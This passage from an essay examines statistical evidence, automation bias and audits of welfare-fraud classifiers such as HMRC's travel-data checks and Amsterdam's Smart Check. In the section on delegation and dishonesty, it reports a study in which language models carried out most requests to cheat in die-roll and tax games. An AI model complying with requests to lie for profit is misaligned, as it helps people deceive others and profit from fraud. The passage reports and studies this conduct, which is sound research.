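A higher threshold does not solve the problem. In one of Thomson's examples, Tice and Simonson independently shoot at a man, who dies from a single pellet. Tice fired 95 of the pellets and Simonson fired 5, so there is a 95 percent chance that Tice killed him. Yet Thomson expects readers to be uncomfortable convicting Tice of murder.

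Thomson's explanation is that the evidence lacks the right causal connection to the crime. In another example, a taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road, and the only evidence against the Red Cab company is that it operated six of the ten taxis in town that night. Red Cab's market share neither caused the accident nor resulted from it. But a witness who says the taxi looked red may be saying so because it was red. Thomson argues that a jury relying on market share is right only by luck, whereas a causal link would guarantee that its verdict is true. The jury need not be certain that it has such a guarantee, but it must be as sure of this as the standard of proof requires.

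Under this distinction, numbers as well as testimony can count as individualised evidence. Thomson accepts that a large gap between the racial make-up of a company's workforce and that of the local population can be individualised evidence of discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the gap and the rejection of a particular applicant. Individualised evidence can also be inaccurate. HMRC's flight records were about particular claimants, and a real flight abroad would have caused the record of it, yet most of the claimants whose benefit HMRC suspended because of these records qualified for it.

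Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, replace the causal link with a test they call *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the believer would probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose a bus causes an accident, and a witness who is right 70 percent of the time says it belonged to the Blue Bus company. If it had belonged to another company, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus. But if the only evidence is that Blue Bus owns 70 percent of the local buses, the court would blame Blue Bus whichever company's bus caused the accident.

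The test is easy to apply to software. An agency can ask whether the software would still have flagged this person if they had been honest. It probably would not have if the flag was based on an undeclared salary, but it would have if the flag was based on a neighbourhood's fraud rate.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann offers counterexamples to both accounts and argues that, on either one, an innocent person can be convicted only if somebody is at fault. But a convincing witness can deceive a court that follows every rule. Thomson's version seems to leave some room for this, since the jury need only be sufficiently sure that it has a guarantee.

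Sarah Moss and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argue that the wrong a mistaken belief would do to someone can raise the standard for holding it, a view known as moral encroachment. Moss argues that anyone judging another person must often take seriously the possibility that that person is an exception to a statistical pattern, and the pattern itself cannot rule this out. The cost formula also requires more certainty when more is at stake, but a strong enough statistic would satisfy it.

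The main reply to all of these accounts is that all evidence is probabilistic. About 30 of every 100 buses that the witness identifies as Blue Buses belong to someone else, and that is also a fact about a group of cases. Thomson answers that we may use statistics to judge how confident to be in a causal link, but that they cannot replace the link. This answer is consistent, but it does not explain why a 70 percent chance of having a guarantee should count for more than a 99 percent chance of being right.

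Enoch and colleagues largely accept the reply, despite having proposed the sensitivity test. They ask whether a parent would choose for their children a criminal justice system that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. They therefore base their case against statistical evidence in law on incentives, adapting an argument by the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico. If 98 percent of the people at a stadium have climbed the fence and the court will convict on that figure, a spectator faces conviction even if he buys a ticket, so the law gives him no reason to buy one. Similarly, a benefits agency that penalised everyone in a high-fraud neighbourhood would give residents no reason to be honest.

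On accuracy alone, the argument for relying on statistics is convincing, because an agency that rejects a reliable statistic for a less reliable witness will harm more innocent people. But the examples assume figures that agencies rarely have. Thomson notes that real statistics are usually much less certain than the pellet count in such examples. A neighbourhood's recorded fraud rate, for instance, depends partly on how often investigators have looked there.

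### Group membership and personal liability

Even certainty that a person belongs to a category may not settle whether harming them is justified. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2005) calls a person *liable* to be killed if they have acted in a way that means killing them would not wrong them. Unlike desert, liability gives no reason to harm someone when the harm is avoidable. McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of unjust harm.

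In one of McMahan's cases, a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian. The driver is blameless but chose an activity known to carry a small risk to others, so the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other way to survive. In another case, a villain has secretly wired a stranger's phone to a bomb, and the stranger is about to make a call that will kill someone. The stranger could not have foreseen this and so is not liable to be killed.

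McMahan (2011) argues in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War* that liability depends on what a person does, not on the group they belong to. The relevant factors include how much they contribute to a threat, whether they could foresee it, and how far harming them would reduce it. On this view, most soldiers who fight for an unjust cause are liable, and most civilians on their side are not. But some soldiers pose no threat, and their opponents can seldom tell which. The law of war avoids the question by allowing each side to attack the other's combatants because of their status.

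McMahan nevertheless accepts a statistical argument for killing. If about 95 percent of the soldiers on the unjust side are liable, it may be permissible, given the evidence, to kill one without knowing anything else about him. Thomson was uneasy about convicting Tice at the same probability. One difference is that a court can acquit Tice of murder without endangering anyone else, whereas a soldier who holds fire may leave innocent people to die. McMahan also argues that soldiers who enter a war zone in uniform are responsible for looking like a threat, even if they are harmless.

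The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that McMahan can draw the line between soldiers and civilians. He argues that many soldiers contribute little to a war, so a standard strict enough to protect civilians would also protect those soldiers, and one loose enough to allow attacks on those soldiers would also allow attacks on many civilians. McMahan replies that even soldiers who never fire a shot have usually gone to war armed and prepared to kill. *Duty and Liability* (2012) makes a different objection, that basing liability on responsibility is too restrictive.

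McMahan's defence of killing on a 95 percent probability is much weaker when software picks the target. A soldier chooses to enter a war zone in uniform, but a man whom a classifier flags for his phone contacts or address has usually done nothing to signal that he is a fighter, and may not know that anyone could take him for one. If he is harmless, he bears no responsibility for the mistake.

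## Experiments on people who review a machine's flags

Organisations that use classifiers usually promise that a person will check each flag before anyone is harmed. That check is useful only if reviewers confirm true flags more often than false ones. Researchers have tested how students, army cadets, civil servants and social workers judge machine output. The results depend heavily on what the reviewer knows besides the machine's answer.

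### Misunderstanding a positive result

In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if you know nothing about their symptoms. The disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test has a false positive rate of 5 percent. Assuming that the test catches every case, the answer is about 2 percent, which only 11 of the 60 gave. The most common answer, from 27 people, was 95 percent, which is what you get by subtracting the false positive rate from 100 percent and ignoring how rare the disease is.

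Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, found that much of the difficulty of such problems comes from how the numbers are presented. They gave 60 students 15 problems, some in percentages and some in counts of people, which they called *natural frequencies*. In the percentage version of one problem, 1 percent of women have breast cancer, 80 percent of those women test positive, and so do 9.6 percent of the others. In the natural frequency version, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990. To find the share of women with positive tests who have cancer, students then only need to divide 8 by 103, the total number who test positive. Without any training, the students reasoned correctly in 16 percent of the percentage problems and 46 percent of the frequency problems.

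Counts help because they already contain the base rate. The number of false positives, 95, depends on how many healthy women there are, while the 9.6 percent rate would be the same if the disease were a hundred times rarer. But most people still got the answer wrong when given counts. *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2017) pooled two decades of such experiments and estimated that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4 to 24 percent.

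An alert screen should therefore show the reviewer how often similar alerts have been correct, as in "Of the last 1,000 alerts like this one, 150 were correct." This wording is less likely to lead reviewers into the mistake the Harvard doctors made than a label such as "95 percent accurate" or "match strength 92". To provide the figure, an agency must have investigated a sample of its old alerts and counted the correct ones separately for strong and weak alerts. The reviewer would then know how many false alerts to expect, but still not which alerts are false.

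### Random advice about whom to kill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output against one's own evidence or judgment. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test for it in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible, and its advice was in fact random.

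The first experiment used 135 people in a laboratory and the second used 423 online.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants' first answers were usually right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though the robot's opinion was random and so gave them no evidence. The robot's appearance mattered little. Participants changed 65 percent of the answers disputed by a plain machine that displayed its verdict in a text box, and 68 percent of those disputed by a talking humanoid.

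Deferring to the robot was reasonable given what participants believed. In the second experiment, they rated it as better at the task than themselves, and people should often defer to an adviser they think is more reliable. The participants' mistake was to assume the robot was competent without evidence. They could not correct this mistake because the image had gone and nobody told them which earlier answers had been right. They were less willing to abandon a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one, which shows some caution about killing.

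People may distrust a machine's moral judgment and still accept its factual judgments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. But in targeting, much of the moral question depends on a factual one. An officer who would never let software decide whether killing is justified may accept its identification of a building as a barracks, and that identification permits the attack.

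### Friend or foe

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task that allowed more independent judgment. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

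Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew almost nothing about AI switched about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to about 25 percent among people with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. But these rates include switches to the right answer, so they measure deference, not error. Participants also had little expertise to rely on, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than guessing. Telling them that the AI was well tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

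Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. They analysed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets switched almost twice as often with a well-tested adviser as with one still in testing.

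Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call *algorithm aversion*, an unwarranted distrust of software. That interpretation is doubtful because their trial totals match the number of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser. The 45 percent therefore seems to include trials in which people already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

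The cadets' training may explain their resistance, but so may other differences between the two groups. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets took part, and they were tested three years after the public, when AI was far more familiar. They also scored 77 percent in the practice round, against 52 percent for the public. The analysis adjusts for this gap, but a practice round of five questions is a rough measure of skill.

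### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer can also be sceptical of some flags and not others. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people assessed teachers. Each participant saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

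The second experiment, with 904 people, varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whichever adviser had made it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. It can make a classifier's errors more discriminatory, even if the classifier treats both groups alike, because reviewers correct false flags mainly for people who do not fit the stereotype.

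The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, selective adherence may return as memories of the scandal fade.

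Automation bias has a narrower meaning in these experiments than in the work of Holbrook and colleagues. People who trust software no more than they trust a human expert may still trust both too much. Someone who is falsely accused is no better off if the reviewer would also have believed a mistaken colleague.

### Why child-protection staff resisted wrong scores

The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In 2016 the county gave its child-abuse hotline staff a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using administrative records to predict outcomes such as a child's removal from home. The tool labelled reports with the highest predicted risks of removal "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The fault made some inputs wrong, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato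 and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff did.

Staff often noticed when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the reports that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. Later decisions supported their judgment. Over half of the families they investigated whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 percent of the others.

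Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all reports with the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They overrode many wrong labels, but this was a weak check because they investigated wrongly labelled reports only slightly less often. The study is therefore better evidence that people catch cases a machine has missed than that they protect people it has wrongly flagged. A "mistake" here means that the score differed from the one the model should have given, which may itself have been wrong about the family. Some wrongly labelled families may also have needed a visit because of what the caller said.

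De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff did not simply follow the tool. They heard the allegation, which the tool did not use. They could open the administrative records, which were correct even when the tool misread them. They had learned the job before the tool was introduced. Holbrook's participants had none of these advantages and could rely only on fading memories.

Two randomised trials support this explanation, although neither tested it directly. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. The teams could consult a risk score for a random selection of families. Children in those families had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams did not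 just pick the highest scores, and their notes suggest that the score helped them concentrate on matters it did not cover, such as a recent change in the household. Grimon and Mills think that group discussion and access to information the algorithm lacked both helped. They estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have alone, but could not test this directly because letting the algorithm decide by itself was legally and practically infeasible.

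In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a similar trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more services and foster-care placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and their families had fewer later reports of maltreatment. Reports are weaker evidence than injuries because they depend on someone calling the hotline.

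The advantage of having learned the job first may not last. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a series of experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI system. They kept making the system's errors after the researchers removed it, and extended them to ambiguous images. Staff who learn to recognise fraud by watching what the software flags may likewise pick up its errors, and their agreement with it would then be little evidence that a flag is correct.

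Explanations may not solve the problem either. Allegheny's tool gave only a number, so staff had to look up the facts themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that listing the inputs might have exposed the fault or persuaded staff to stop looking up the facts. Experiments with language models give some support to the second possibility. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. A language model's fluent paragraph about why a claimant looks suspicious could have the same effect on a caseworker.

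More accurate software can also make human review less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 flags are wrong and reviewers catch half of them, 50 innocent people are penalized. If an upgrade cuts the wrong flags to 50 but reviewers stop checking, 50 innocent people are still penalized.

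### When nearly every alert is false

Conditions are the opposite in most fraud and sanctions screening, where real frauds and sanctions matches are rare and reviewers spend their days dismissing false alerts. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a computer task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were genuine. The fraud classifier described earlier was right in 15 percent of its flags. A reviewer who matched that rate by taking a random 15 percent of the flags seriously would miss 85 percent of the real frauds among them.

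Hospitals have a similar problem with software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the alerts. Many overrides were sensible, since many alerts did not matter for the patient. *Alert fatigue* is hard to cure because a reviewer who dismisses alerts without reading them will seldom be wrong.

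People miss more targets when targets are rare, even when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage at an airport. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find, although in other tasks they respond to rarity by counting more things as targets.

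A reviewer who dismisses almost every flag can indirectly harm innocent people, because missed cases put pressure on an agency to lower its threshold, which produces more false alerts. One remedy is to mix test cases with known answers into the queue, as airports do by projecting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. An agency could include people known to be innocent as well as known offenders, to measure how often its reviewers confirm a false flag.

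### Delegation and dishonesty

People who set up a classifier can also behave differently because a machine will carry out the work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), using a game in which participants privately saw a die roll and earned more money for reporting a higher number. In the first experiment, 597 people either reported ten rolls themselves or instructed a machine to do it. A second experiment, with 801 people, made delegation optional and produced similar results.

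| How the participant reported | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number on the die | 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Turning the dial towards profit leaves some doubt about a person's intentions, because it is a less definite act than reporting a six that never came up. However, the results held when the researchers changed the labels, and the difference is very large.

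The effect came mainly from vague instructions. When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from another person in the die game, and only slightly more in a second game about declaring income for tax. But human agents followed only 25 to 40 percent of the requests for full cheating, although the researchers paid them to comply. Four language models followed about 95 percent in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. Forbidding the specific lie reduced compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

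None of the participants was deciding whether to accuse anyone, so applying the result to categories that permit harm to the people in them requires an inference. A manager who tells a fraud system to "maximise recovered payments" is doing much the same thing as a participant setting the dial in the experiment. The system may reach the target by accusing people on weak evidence, which the manager might have refused to order directly. A manager who had to write down the rule "accuse anyone whose employer reported a different figure" would at least have to consider what it meant.

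### Laboratory stakes

No participant in these laboratory experiments could kill or impoverish anyone, and it is unclear whether real stakes would make people more or less likely to follow the software. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But accountability can also encourage people to defer to the software, because an analyst who clears a flagged suspect will have to explain any later attack, while one who confirms a false flag can blame the software.

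Real reviewers also work under different conditions from Holbrook's participants, who made 12 decisions with unlimited time. Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on some targets in Gaza. The random advice in the experiments was wrong far more often than most deployed software, so participants had more errors to accept but also more reason to distrust it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble military targeting and that they tested no one with relevant expertise. The child-protection trials avoid these problems, but they concern the decision to open an investigation, which staff at a later stage could still end without further action.

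In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms that showed cancer to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30 percent of them, compared with 12 percent when radiologists read the same images in a test where half the cases were cancers. The researchers attribute the gap to the rarity of cancer in normal screening. Radiologists missed more in the clinic even though they believed every image there belonged to a woman awaiting her result, while mistakes in the test put no patient in danger.

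## Pilots and audits of benefit-fraud screening

Several benefit agencies have tried classifiers on real claims, and auditors and journalists have published the results. The figure most often quoted is the share of flags that were correct. Judging whether a tool is worth using also requires knowing how often the agency's checks would find problems without it. A tool that is right 30 percent of the time would be a great improvement on random checks that find a problem in 3 percent of claims, but worse than experienced staff who find one in 40 percent of the claims they pick.

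### HMRC's pilot

Families can easily keep claiming Child Benefit by mistake. A parent who claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child is 16, so HMRC depends on families to report a move abroad. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office about using travel records to find families who had moved without reporting it. The law permitting the exchange required a pilot first.

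The pilot ran from March to December 2024. HMRC sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office searched 12 months of airline data for long absences. Both departments knew that the data had faults besides the cancelled trips. Britain does not collect border-control data on people leaving, and the Home Office could not share its data on people arriving. The Home Office advised HMRC to treat a match only as a reason to ask questions.

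Because the pilot used a random sample, it allows a rough estimate of the false positive rate, which few agencies can give. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC investigated 4,183 matches and found 2,245 of the claimants ineligible. The other 1,938 were wrongly flagged, and they were about 1 percent of the eligible claimants in the sample. They made up nearly half of the matches because the ineligible claimants HMRC found were also only about 1 percent of the sample. The pilot could not measure sensitivity.

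Payroll records cleared 527 people before HMRC contacted them. Of the 3,656 enquiries it then opened, 61 percent ended with a finding of ineligibility. HMRC compared this with 50 percent for its other Child Benefit checks and about 40 percent for its former checks on tax credits. Those checks also targeted suspicious claims, so they were harder to beat than random checks, which would have found perhaps one or two people living abroad in every hundred claims. But the 61 percent overstates the accuracy of the travel data, because the payroll check had already removed some people the travel data had wrongly flagged. Without the payroll check, the figure would have been 54 percent.

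HMRC took the 61 percent as support for stopping payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. By then it had already stopped the payments of 1,411 eligible families.

### What changed in the 2025 rollout

HMRC had planned to run the full operation with experienced officers from its tax credits work, but they were not free in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes judgment, because a payment may be a pension or come from an employer overseas, and HMRC thought the task too complicated for beginners. Operational and policy staff therefore decided at a workshop in May 2025 to move the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after benefit payments had stopped. HMRC's internal auditors later found that no senior official was responsible for the operation and that nobody had formally assessed the risks of the change.

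In another change, which nobody had decided on, the Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of one. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. About the same proportion of claimants matched as in the pilot, so HMRC could not have detected the change from the match rate. The longer search made it more likely that HMRC would question parents about an absence that had ended before their child was born.

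HMRC also sent an untested form with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot, to anyone whose records showed a trip to a European Economic Area country. HMRC believes this was most of the claimants. A form this long can burden families, and it can also distort the results because an eligible parent who gives up on it can be counted as ineligible.

Some of the errors did not involve a missed flight or an unrecorded return. Tina Pearson, a single parent in Yorkshire, had no passport and had never been to Spain, where HMRC believed she had moved. She thought its letter was a scam and ignored it until her payment failed to arrive, according to *'Deeply troubling'*, an article by The Detail, the Northern Irish news site that first exposed the problem. Around 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of Belfast and come home through Dublin.

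The National Audit Office compared the results of the two stages as of April 2026:

| | Pilot | 2025 rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

Moving the payroll check does not by itself explain the fall from 54 to 38 percent, because both columns include the people whom payroll records cleared. But the move increased the harm to those people. In the pilot, they never heard from HMRC, whereas in the rollout 5,327 families lost their payments until somebody looked at the payroll records.

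HMRC attributes the fall to its leniency after the problems emerged, through telephone confirmations and a simpler payroll check that favoured claimants. The five-year search may also have contributed, because travel records covering more years are more likely to be missing a return journey. The published figures are not enough to separate these causes.

### Why the press figures differ

At least five different counts of the eligible families have appeared in public, mainly because HMRC gave out figures while it was still deciding cases.

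| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 3,673 | not given | not given |
| 30 November 2025 | 14,994 | 1,019 | 7,781 |
| January 2026 | about 17,000 | not given | not given |
| March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | about 500 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |

Headlines about the November count reported that 63 percent of the families had legitimate claims and only 4.3 percent were claiming wrongly. Both percentages were shares of all 23,794 cases, a third of which were still open. HMRC also cleared eligible families first. By the end of December it had finished nearly all the cases that ended in the family's favour but only 10 percent of the others, so the 4.3 percent figure was certain to rise.

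The January figure, in Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, was too high because HMRC had made errors in recording its results, according to a summary of its correction in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The small changes between March and April probably reflect claimants who challenged a decision. About 14 percent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later reversed on appeal, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

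In the April figures, the best available, 59 percent of the claimants whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible, or 61 percent of the cases HMRC had decided. The National Audit Office's press release refers to "over 8000" eligible claimants whose payments HMRC suspended. This seems to be the 8,829 whom HMRC cleared through an enquiry, and to leave out the 5,327 cleared through payroll records, who also lost their payments. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* describes 23,000 families as wrongly cut off, but that number includes everyone HMRC suspended.

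### Savings and the cost to families

HMRC estimates that the 2025 rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. The estimated saving is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or roughly three years of payments to a family of average size, so it depends on how long the payments would otherwise have continued. HMRC had used the pilot to project savings of £366 million over five years. It expected the rollout and some smaller checks together to return about £14 for every pound spent, while the government usually asks for at least £3.

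This kind of ratio compares the fraud and error prevented with the cost of running the checks. It leaves out the weeks that eligible families spend without their money, so suspending more families in error hardly changes the return. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, an average of £63. It regards the low total as a sign that the effects on claimants were limited. But it offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, and it could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average. It had also taken more than 22,500 calls about the operation.

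HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026 at 50 new cases a week, rising to 100 in the second half of April. It moved the payroll check back to the start of the process, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded Northern Irish claimants who had travelled to Ireland. These checks will not remove every error. Payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or out of work, and in the pilot they cleared only 27 percent of the eligible people matched by the travel data. For the rest, the month's notice before any suspension is the more important protection.

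### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored welfare applications by how much they seemed to need investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. It gave journalists the model's code and ran tests for them on confidential data. The journalists published the results in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

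The model used 15 features, covering matters such as housing, income, assets and earlier benefits. The features did not include the applicant's gender, nationality or ethnic background. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. One employee then decided whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the final decision, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's register entry, *Researchworthiness*. An investigator could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so even an enquiry that found nothing could be distressing.

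The city trained the model on past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases as worth investigating, but in everyday work caseworkers sent only about 7 percent of applicants for investigation. As with Elkan's fraud scores, a model trained on such data gives scores that are too high for the real population. If the true share was 7 percent, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a probability of about 9 percent. The labels were also weak because, as the city admitted, staff disagreed about what was worth investigating. The model could also learn any prejudice in their earlier decisions.

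### Why measures of fairness conflict

Lighthouse Reports published four measures of how the original model treated applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, since a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The results differ because the two groups had different base rates. The table implies that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were worth investigating. By Bayes' rule, if a model had the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both groups, its flags would be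 wrong more often in the group with the lower base rate. A model can therefore equalise either those two rates or the reliability of its flags, but not both, unless it makes no false flags.

The model was weak. A flag multiplied the odds that an application needed investigation by about 1.7 for Dutch applicants and 1.3 for others (the likelihood ratios). Flags on non-Dutch applicants were weaker evidence but more often correct, because more of that group counted as worth investigating to begin with. The same was true of black defendants in ProPublica's COMPAS data, and in both cases the base rates came from official decisions.

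Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that mistaken investigations would fall evenly on the groups. The choice is defensible but does not treat honest applicants equally. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the applicants in each group. Because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was honest, an honest non-Dutch applicant would have a 37 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 28 percent for an honest Dutch applicant.

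A model that makes mistakes cannot achieve perfect equality on every measure while the base rates differ, but it can become less biased on several measures at once. Flagging fewer non-Dutch applicants would narrow the gaps in the first three rows together, and a more accurate model could narrow all four. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it describes it as a game of whack-a-mole in which less bias by one measure always means more by another.

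### The live pilot and the reversal of bias

Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, which experts re-examined without consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 percent more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The caseworkers the model was meant to improve on had different biases. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, but seem to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

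The city responded by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the opposite. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and suspicion, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared on the test data. The correction did not extend to other groups, and the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

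In 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications for about three months. Lighthouse Reports dates this live pilot from June to August, and the city's register dates it from April to July. The model's bias had reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, but each was about as likely to find something as under the old process. The city abandoned the model in November 2023.

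Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, which fits the inflated scores. Raising it could have reduced the number of investigations but would not necessarily have corrected the bias, which nobody has explained. The bias correction may have been too strong for the 2023 applicants, who could have differed from those in the test. Three months of applications may also have been too few to compare small groups reliably.

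The pilot also did not show whether the model was fairer than the caseworkers. It replaced them completely, so there were no human decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. Assigning each application at random to the model or to a caseworker would have allowed this comparison. In the earlier test, the model had looked fairer than the old process, and the city's register, last changed in September 2025, still lists this as one of the model's advantages.

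### The Department for Work and Pensions

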